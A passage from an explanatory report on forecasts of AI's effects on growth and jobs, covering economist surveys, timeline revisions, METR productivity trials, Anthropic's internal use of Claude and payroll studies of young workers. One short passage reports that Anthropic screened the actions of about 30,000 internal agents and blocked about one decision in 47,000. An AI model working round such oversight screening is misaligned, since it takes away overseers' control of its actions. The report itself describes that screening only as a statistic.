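To find out what separates the forecasts, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each economist's answers. Suppose you pick one of the economists at random, then pick a level of AI progress according to its probability, then draw a growth rate from that economist's forecast for that level. If you did this many times, you would get a wide spread of growth rates. The researchers split the spread, measured as variance, into four parts:

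| Source of the spread | GDP growth to 2030 | Labour force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what a given level of AI would do | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what a given level of AI would do | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure which level AI will reach | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about which level AI will reach | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about the effects of AI rather than the pace of AI progress.

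Karger and colleagues use two imaginary forecasters to show that the method could have given a different answer. The first gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%. Their overall forecasts are 4.4% and about 2.8%, and differences between the levels of AI account for 89% of the spread.

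The real economists' answers look different because they expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at about 7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. Moving from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. The finding therefore depends partly on the economists' belief that much better AI would change the economy only modestly. Among people who think rapid progress would bring growth of 15%, the same disagreement about its odds would produce much larger differences in expected growth.

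This may explain why Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues reject this for their own respondents, but they concede that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations. They and Cunningham could both be right if his claim explains how most economists differ from those people and theirs explains how economists differ from each other.

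The calculation merges slow and moderate progress into one level, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about AI's economic effects. That probably matters little for growth by 2030, because the economists' medians for the two levels are only 0.6 points apart. The results for 2050 are more doubtful, because the descriptions specify what AI can do in 2030 but not over the next twenty years. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 might disagree about how far AI improves after that, and the calculation would count this too as disagreement about economic effects. Some of the 39.7% for labour force participation is probably disagreement about AI progress after 2030.

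Another survey supports the result for 2030. In February and March 2026, a separate panel answered a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid AI progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but forecast nearly the same economic growth to 2030, at 2.5%.

None of this shows how much experts disagree about what AI can do now. Karger and colleagues briefly quizzed respondents on published facts, such as the length of the longest software tasks that METR had found AI could do in August 2025 (a few hours), but did not ask whether AI could already deliver professional work that a client would accept. The survey also closed in February 2026, when the best agent completed about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, compared with 41% in November. METR's November estimate of task length, about a working week, already exceeds the slow description for software,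 although METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and co-authors shows how much the wording of a question can change a forecast. They asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

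An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts, since both questions asked respondents to consider only what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. Perhaps the researchers thought of separate exercises with clear answers when they read "task", and of a surgeon or a head teacher with all their responsibilities when they read "occupation". If so, they were unknowingly making the same distinction as people who accept the task claim but reject the professional-work claim.

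The 2022 survey had put the dates even further apart, at 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the forecasts moved by 13 and 48 years in a single year. These dates are now mainly of historical interest, but they are a good reason to check the exact question before quoting any expert's date for "human-level" AI. Karger and colleagues' detailed descriptions reduce the ambiguity, though two people can still imagine different machines from the same description.

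### What happened to the radiologists

The ten years Hinton gave AI to become better than radiologists at reading scans ended in 2026. He had also advised people to stop training radiologists, wrongly assuming that hospitals would need fewer of them. Steve Lohr of the *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to more than 400 people. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

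He forecast one ability fairly well, but his main mistake was to treat it as the whole job. If medical schools had taken his advice, today's shortage of radiologists would be worse.

Supporters of the gradual view like this example, which shows that someone can predict AI's abilities well and still be wrong about employment. It is weaker evidence about the next ten years, because the products that hospitals bought each did a narrow job with images, and a broader system would take over more of the work. Medicine also has stricter rules than most office work about who may sign a report.

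### Too low in January, probably too high by March

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted how AI would progress that year. At the time, METR's 50% task-length horizon for the best model was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend to December gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up recently, and the middle 60% of her forecast ranged from 15 to 40 hours.

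In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, half of what Cotra had forecast for December, ten months later. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she called her forecasts much too conservative. METR's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she did not rely on the exact number. But Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

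METR's November results suggest that Cotra overcorrected. They show a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which would grow to roughly 50 hours by the end of December if horizons double every 3.6 months. That is twice her January median and about half her revised guess. Neither forecast can be scored exactly, because METR changed its tasks during the year and horizons this long are very uncertain. Still, the January range looks better now than it did to her in the spring.

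Both errors concerned capability, and Cotra made no claim about how many programmers would lose their jobs. Capability forecasts can also be too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overestimated progress on benchmarks, though its author didn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much as a result. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks.

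### The long way back to 2027

The best-documented series of revisions comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, explained that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that other authors expected the events later. It described the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. Many readers, however, took the title as a firm prediction.

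For Kokotajlo, 2027 was the single most likely year, which can be well before the median. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of reaching a milestone in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each of the next eleven years thinks 2027 is the likeliest year, but gives only even odds that it will happen by the end of 2030. In January 2026 several newspapers compared the old likeliest year with newer medians and reported a large delay. The group responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had given for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks:

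| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The forecast dates then moved closer again. The earlier milestone of an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. The three also estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in their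 scenario.

Three months later they changed their minds much more sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Cotra reacted similarly, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research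 right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the AI researcher. The agreement between these methods is limited support for the dates, because they draw heavily on evidence about one company, including its employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues called their analysis of why the August model had failed highly preliminary. That model was so wrong about the next three months that it may not deserve much trust about the next fourteen, although it erred by predicting too little. Lifland's median date also shifted later by four years between April and November 2025, so another large revision in either direction would not be surprising.

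The group's errors about use followed a different pattern from Hinton's. In an earlier check of the *AI 2027* predictions, the speed-up that AI gave to research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while AI companies' revenue had reached 80%, according to a discussion on Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter. One of the scenario's authors added there that revenue had since risen above the prediction. But revenue measures how much people buy, and a firm can pay for AI without reorganising any work around it.

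Even a correct forecast about 2027 would not settle the dispute about jobs. Lifland and colleagues predict what AI will be able to do, but Hinton's example shows that this can be a poor guide to employment in the same decade. The economists in the Karger survey still expected unemployment of 6% when they had to assume that AI would outperform every freelance programmer and paralegal by 2030. Nobody has yet been able to test that judgement, because no economy has had such AI.

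## What workplaces and labour statistics show so far

People have used AI at work since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so some of its effects should be visible. METR has timed programmers with and without AI, Anthropic has estimated how much of its own work Claude does, and economists have searched payroll records and surveys for signs that AI has reduced employment. The effects look large inside Anthropic, uncertain among programmers elsewhere and close to zero in national labour statistics.

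### Timing programmers with and without AI

The Remote Labor Index and METR's task-length horizons measure what AI can do alone, while METR's trials with programmers measure how much AI helps a person. AI can help more than its unaided results suggest when a programmer fixes code that would have failed a benchmark, and less when she spends an afternoon trying to fix code she could have written herself in an hour.

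METR's first trial used data from February to June 2025. Experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR, 2026), but the programmers thought it was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026).

The slowdown finding is out of date because today's models are far better at software than those of early 2025. But the programmers' misjudgement of their own productivity is still relevant, since many later claims about AI's benefits rely on users' estimates of theirs.

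In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In November 2026 it piloted a different design.

| Trial | Comparison | Result | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AI allowed or forbidden | 19% more time with AI | 2% to 39% more |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | AI allowed or forbidden | 18% less time with AI | 38% less to 9% more |
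| Late 2025, new programmers | AI allowed or forbidden | 4% less time with AI | 15% less to 9% more |
| November 2026 pilot | Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.4 hours with Fable 5 matched 8 hours with Opus 4.6 | |

Some posts presented the 18% as proof of a productivity boost, which Bowley rightly calls a misreading. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

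Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take her five hours each, with or without AI. The other two take 20 hours each by hand but only two with AI. Her whole list takes 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a saving of 45%. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving from AI. METR notes that the problem affects only a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias, but in this example two of the ten tasks account for all the savings.

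The trial had other faults. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept more people away. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long each task had taken. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Programmers also said that AI changed which tasks they attempted and how much documentation they wrote, so an hour saved in the trial may not be worth an hour of ordinary work.

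METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary for supporters, states more firmly that newer models "cause material acceleration". That is a reasonable guess about the direction of the effect, but the longer account describes the data as only very weak evidence about its size.

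The November pilot avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

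Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it compares two models and can't show how much either helps. If Opus 4.6 already doubled a person's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make the same person 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.5 times as fast. The task also has a clear score, the script's running time, so the result is weak evidence about work that relies heavily on judgement.

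AI can do a lot of this kind of work alone. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The participants in the METR pilot may therefore have contributed less than the models.

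### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company added to its products and internal systems. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80%. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), citing the company's filing for its share offering, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September.

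Few other organisations are close to this. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code made about 4% of all changes on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Anthropic's staff build the tool, know its weaknesses and don't pay the retail price, so their experience is a poor guide to what other software firms see now, though it may be an early example of what those firms will see later.

Writing 90% of the code is also much less than doing 90% of the job. Suppose an engineer spends 12 of her 40 weekly hours writing code and the other 28 deciding what to build, reading colleagues' code and talking to users. If AI does 90% of the writing, she saves 10.8 hours, or 27% of her week, before counting the time she spends checking its code.

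Claude's share of the code can also rise without people writing any less. According to the same filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If people wrote the remaining tenth, each of them would be writing up to 4.5 times as much code as in 2024, which is almost certainly not the case, so the human share is probably far below a tenth. Because output per engineer has grown so much, most of Claude's code must be additional to what engineers used to write, instead of replacing it.

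Some of the additional code is for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably didn't save four years of salary, because a manager was unlikely to have assigned anyone to the work for that long.

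Estimates of the overall gain vary with what people count:

| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | July to September 2026 | over 45 times |
| Research staff's estimates of their own output, compared with no AI | March 2026 | about 4 times (median) |
| Company's estimate of research speed, compared with no AI | August 2026 | less than 2 times |
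| METR's estimate of progress on well-defined tasks, compared with the earlier pace | August to October 2026 | about 2 times |

The amount of code grew more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, but nobody suggests that research sped up as much. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. It also thinks the true gain in March was somewhat below the 130 employees' median estimate of four times. That caution is sensible, because the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

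More code can still imply a substantial gain in productivity. In a July note listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. Under one common assumption, if code accounts for a third of what makes research productive and everything else stays the same, output rises with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times the code then doubles output, and 45 times the code multiplies it by about 3.6. If code accounts for only a fifth, output is multiplied by about 1.5 and 2.1 instead. These figures are too high if the extra code is less useful than the old code, as it usually would be when people do their most valuable work first.

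Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is compatible with Kwa's argument, because researchers who each get twice as much done still share the same computers for their experiments, so the company as a whole speeds up less. METR reviewed the report in November and thought it understated the acceleration.

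METR based its own estimate on 11 weeks of examining internal performance data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found progress had sped up by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and by a factor of 1.4 if it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

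Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in March, and worked with people on over 90% of it. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, adds that no part of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time. The company screened all their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

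Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26%, and the Center for AI Safety's experience with an AI judge suggests that such ratings can be too high. The rise since March is better evidence than the 26% itself, provided that the ratings didn't become more lenient over the same period. A person supervised the work Claude led, and people still had to decide which work was worth doing, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers.

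Anthropic still finds large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals. In one project, Claude-based agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. The agents used 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

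In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. An AI judge preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The models therefore improved on these decisions within five months, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test only included moments when they had chosen badly.

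Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Decoder. The company now has Claude read every proposed change first, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University, found that employment had fallen among young US workers in occupations exposed to AI, but not among older workers or in less exposed occupations.

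The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) updates these results with records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for one in six US workers. The lab follows 25,000 firms that used ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the lab could identify. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, divides them into five groups and compares the groups' employment growth since November 2022.

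| Yearly growth in employment since November 2022 | Most exposed group | Least exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Workers of all ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

By April 2026 these rates add up to about 12% fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations and 7% more in the least exposed. The occupations that lost young workers include software development and customer service, while the number of young home health aides grew. The lab finds a weak version of this pattern among workers up to age 34 and none among older workers. It also reports that the decline among young workers has deepened since the first paper.

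To separate automation from augmentation, the lab also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell, or grew less, in occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks to Claude. The lab found no clear pattern in those where people mostly work with Claude on tasks. One would expect this difference if AI were replacing junior staff, and a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce it. However, people often use coding agents for programming, a field that had its own troubles in these years, so a few large occupations could account for much of the pattern.

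The sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years. If a graduate joined a new AI company instead of an old software firm, the data would show one fewer worker at the old firm and omit the new job. The lab also warns that the sample does not represent the whole US labour market. The least exposed occupations, which serve as the comparison group, employed only 6.4% of the people in the sample, and demand for some physical jobs, such as home care, is rising as the population ages. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect growth in care work unrelated to AI.

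### Interest rates, remote work and firms that use AI

ChatGPT's effect on employment is hard to isolate because of when it was released. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, and many software companies had just finished hiring rapidly during the pandemic. A firm can save money by freezing hiring, which hurts young people most because they don't yet have a job to keep. A fall in the number of young workers while the number of older ones stays stable could therefore result from higher interest rates as easily as from AI.

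Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the pattern remained when they controlled for changes in interest rates and remote work, and when they excluded the technology industry. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The decline has also deepened, which is slight evidence against this explanation, since the effect of a single round of rate rises should eventually fade, while AI has kept improving.

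Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler also found that junior workers' share of hiring had fallen in exposed occupations, but concluded that exposure to remote work could explain it. Firms may hesitate to hire beginners whom nobody can train in person. Their result conflicts with the Stanford team's partly because most jobs that AI can help with are desk jobs, which people can also do from home. If 90 out of 100 exposed occupations allow remote work, researchers can observe the effect of AI without remote work in only the other ten, and small differences in method can change the answer. Another difference is that Lambert and Schindler studied hiring, while the Stanford team studied how many people were employed.

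A better test is to compare junior employment at firms that use AI and firms that don't. Two studies did this and got different results. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used US résumés and job advertisements. They found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to those that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms also increasingly left tasks suited to AI out of their advertisements for junior jobs.

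Using Danish data, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern as the Stanford team. But changes in a firm's employment were unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI. This is the strongest evidence against the simplest explanation, that employers are replacing beginners with chatbots. If they were, firms that encourage chatbot use should employ fewer beginners than firms that don't.

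The studies may differ because they define adoption differently. A bank that tells its staff they may use a chatbot has changed much less than one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents, and employees at banks that have done neither may be using chatbots anyway. A firm can also lose jobs to AI without using it. A translation agency that bans AI will still lose work if its customers start translating their own documents with AI, and it may respond by hiring no trainees. The Danish comparison would then show no difference between firms, even though AI had caused the losses. That possibility weakens Humlum and Vestergaard's result as evidence that AI has had no effect, but it isn't evidence of an effect.

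A 2026 study by Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT appeared, but that some of the decline may have started earlier. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months, so an immediate fall suggests that something else contributed, at least at first. An effect of AI on hiring is much more plausible in 2025 and 2026, when agents could complete longer tasks.

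There is good evidence that young people's position has worsened in occupations exposed to AI, since several teams found this in different data and in two countries. The evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker.

### The search for missing jobs in the whole economy

Studies of all workers have mostly found no clear effect of AI on employment. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, published its first analysis of data from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. It found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed since ChatGPT appeared. The researchers also found no sign that unemployed people increasingly came from exposed jobs, as they explain in an article for Brookings, a Washington research institute.

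The lab's 2026 analysis again finds little relationship between AI exposure and employment, according to the Stanford team's review of the research. A follow-up by Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn accounts for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and finds no relationship. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment grew more in exposed sectors, but their US data end in 2024, before most firms used agents.

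Yale's and Stanford's results are easy to reconcile because the affected group is small. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the workers in Stanford's sample, and the most exposed occupations employed 38.3% of the sample. If young workers were as likely as others to be in those occupations, about 130,000 of the 4.6 million workers were young and highly exposed. A 12% fall in this group's employment would remove about 16,000 jobs, or 0.35% of the sample's workforce, over almost three and a half years, which is roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. A national household survey could easily miss a change this small, and older workers in the same occupations may have gained jobs over the same period.

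Yale's check on the unemployed is also better at detecting layoffs than jobs that firms never offered, so it can miss the people most likely to be affected. The household survey records an unemployed person's last job. A graduate who would have become a junior programmer but has never worked has no last job, so she does not raise the measured AI exposure of the unemployed. If she takes a job in a café, the check leaves her out because she isn't unemployed.

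### Productivity has not changed pace

If AI were already doing a lot of the economy's work, each hour of human work should produce noticeably more. The Stanford lab looked for such a change in total factor productivity and found no break from recent growth rates.

A rough calculation suggests that AI's contribution would be hard to detect in productivity statistics even if it were real. Karger and colleagues told their respondents that generative AI had recently assisted about 3.4% of working hours. If those hours became 35% more productive, the low end of the gains that Korinek and colleagues assumed, total output per hour would be about 1.2% higher than without AI. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT appeared, this is 0.4 percentage points a year. Annual productivity growth often changes by more than that because of recessions, energy prices or revisions to the data. Firms that are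 reorganising may also look less productive for a while, as the J-curve predicts.

The calculation probably gives too high a figure, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively and that their firms benefit from all of it. Chen and Stratton found that only part of programmers' gains reached their firms' output. Many employees also use AI for things that matter little to output, such as polishing an email that was already good enough.

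The Stanford lab tracks 12 national indicators that would change if AI were about to cause explosive economic growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the strong indicators is the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, which should approach 100% if machines can do all the work. This share is rising, but it was rising long before ChatGPT, so it deserves less weight than its "strong" rating implies. One of the mild indicators is computing equipment's share of all business equipment, which has only recovered to its early-2000s level.

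Figures on AI use are also mixed. The share of people who say they use AI, at work or privately, has generally risen, but some recent surveys show a fall at work. Firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia plan to use AI more over the next three years for everything except generating text. People who have adopted coding agents use them heavily. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Based on prices for similar freelance jobs, it also estimates that the value of their typical task rose by about 25% in seven months.

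### Why small totals fit both views

People who hold the gradual view expect figures like these. On that view, AI helps with many tasks and some programmers get a lot more done, but most firms have not yet reorganised, so employment and productivity barely change. The decline among young workers also fits this view, which allows for early losses in a few occupations.

The same figures are also compatible with the rapid view. Most of the data describe AI from before the summer of 2026, and the Stanford sample ends in April, before AI's large gains on the Remote Labor Index. Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20% unemployment runs until May 2030, so large effects in 2026 would have been early even by his schedule.

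To illustrate the problem, the table projects forward the estimate above that jobs lost among young workers equal 0.35% of the sample's workforce. In one projection, total losses keep growing by 0.1 percentage points a year, and in the other they double every year.

| April | Same pace | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| 2027 | 0.45% | 0.7% |
| 2028 | 0.55% | 1.4% |
| 2029 | 0.65% | 2.8% |
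| 2030 | 0.75% | 5.6% |
| 2031 | 0.85% | 11.2% |

Neither column is a forecast, and the payroll data does not show that losses double every year. But in April 2027 the two paths would differ by only a quarter of a percentage point, a gap economists could easily attribute to interest rates or a weak year for software companies. By 2031, fewer than one worker in a hundred would have lost their job on the first path, compared with about one in nine on the second.

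On the second path, all jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations would be gone by April 2029, because these workers made up only about 2.8% of the sample at the start. Any further losses would have to come from older workers or from less exposed occupations. So far the Stanford lab has found only a weak decline among workers in their late twenties and early thirties, and none among older workers.

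## Which observations would tell the two views apart

An observation favours one view over another only if it is more likely under that view. Supporters of the gradual and rapid views both expect AI to keep improving on today's benchmarks, so another record score does little to show which view is right. They disagree more about how long professionals will spend reviewing AI's work before accepting it.

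The likelihood ratio expresses this difference as a number. It is the probability of an observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. It shows how far the observation should move the odds between them:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability under the rapid view / probability under the gradual view)

The probabilities below are invented. They are for the end of 2028. The last two columns assume a reader who initially thinks the two views are equally likely.

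| Observation | Rapid view | Gradual view | Likelihood ratio | Chance of rapid view if it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best model passes 95% on a current benchmark | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Experts review each accepted project in half the time and miss no more errors | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% | 33% |

A stalled benchmark score would be as informative as review times that did not fall, but both sides think a stall is unlikely. Following benchmarks is therefore usually a poor way to learn about this dispute.

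The method works only if each side commits to its probabilities in advance, since almost any result can look predictable afterwards. Multiplying the ratios of closely related observations is also a mistake. If one better model both raises acceptance rates and shortens reviews, and each observation has a ratio of 3, multiplying them to get 9 would count some of the same evidence twice.

### What both sides already expect

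In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found hardly any. The workshop led to a joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Asterisk published that November.

Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat experts on every benchmark that developers cited for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI would spread gradually, and that people would move on to other tasks, before "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. High benchmark scores therefore don't refute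 Narayanan and Kapoor, and slow adoption in 2026 doesn't refute *AI 2027*. Slow adoption is stronger evidence against Amodei's forecast that unemployment would rise sooner.

In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They accept that their view will have failed if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

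The two sides agree on less than they did in 2025, when both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". Lifland and his colleagues now see a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Suppose they say 50% and Narayanan and Kapoor would say 1%. If such AI appeared before 2028, the odds would shift fiftyfold towards the Lifland group's view. Its absence would be modest evidence for the gradual view, shifting the odds about twofold.

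### Five tests

The table lists five tests that could distinguish the two views sooner than waiting for strong AGI would. Neither side has published numbers for most of them, so the predictions are inferences from what each side has argued.

| Test | What it is about | Gradual view | Rapid view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided acceptance on new, unpublished projects | What AI can do now | Rises, but stays well below a professional's rate in many fields | Reaches a professional's rate in most fields by about 2028 |
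| Human hours for each accepted result | What AI can do now | Fall slowly, because people still have to brief and check | Fall by more than half within two or three years |
| Success on months-long work with slow feedback | What AI can do now | Stays rare for many years | Follows success on short tasks by a year or two |
| Firms handing over whole roles | What happens later | Rare, and much of the work reappears elsewhere | Common in several occupations by 2030 |
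| Delay between a capability and its wide use | What happens later | Stays long | Shrinks with each generation of AI |

Only the tests of what happens later bear directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption.

### New projects that nobody has published

The Remote Labor Index already tests whether a client would accept the work, and the best score is now 41.3%. But a fixed set of projects becomes less informative as developers improve their models on similar work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that developers can optimise for any task precise enough to be used in a benchmark.

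A better test would use new projects each time. Every six months, a panel could find 240 clients who need work done. For each project, a freelancer and an AI would both work from the client's brief, and the client would decide whether to accept each version without knowing who made it. The panel would also run the newest model on the previous round's projects. If the model passed 60% of the old projects and 45% of the new ones, while freelancers did equally well on both, it probably did better on the old ones because it was familiar with them.

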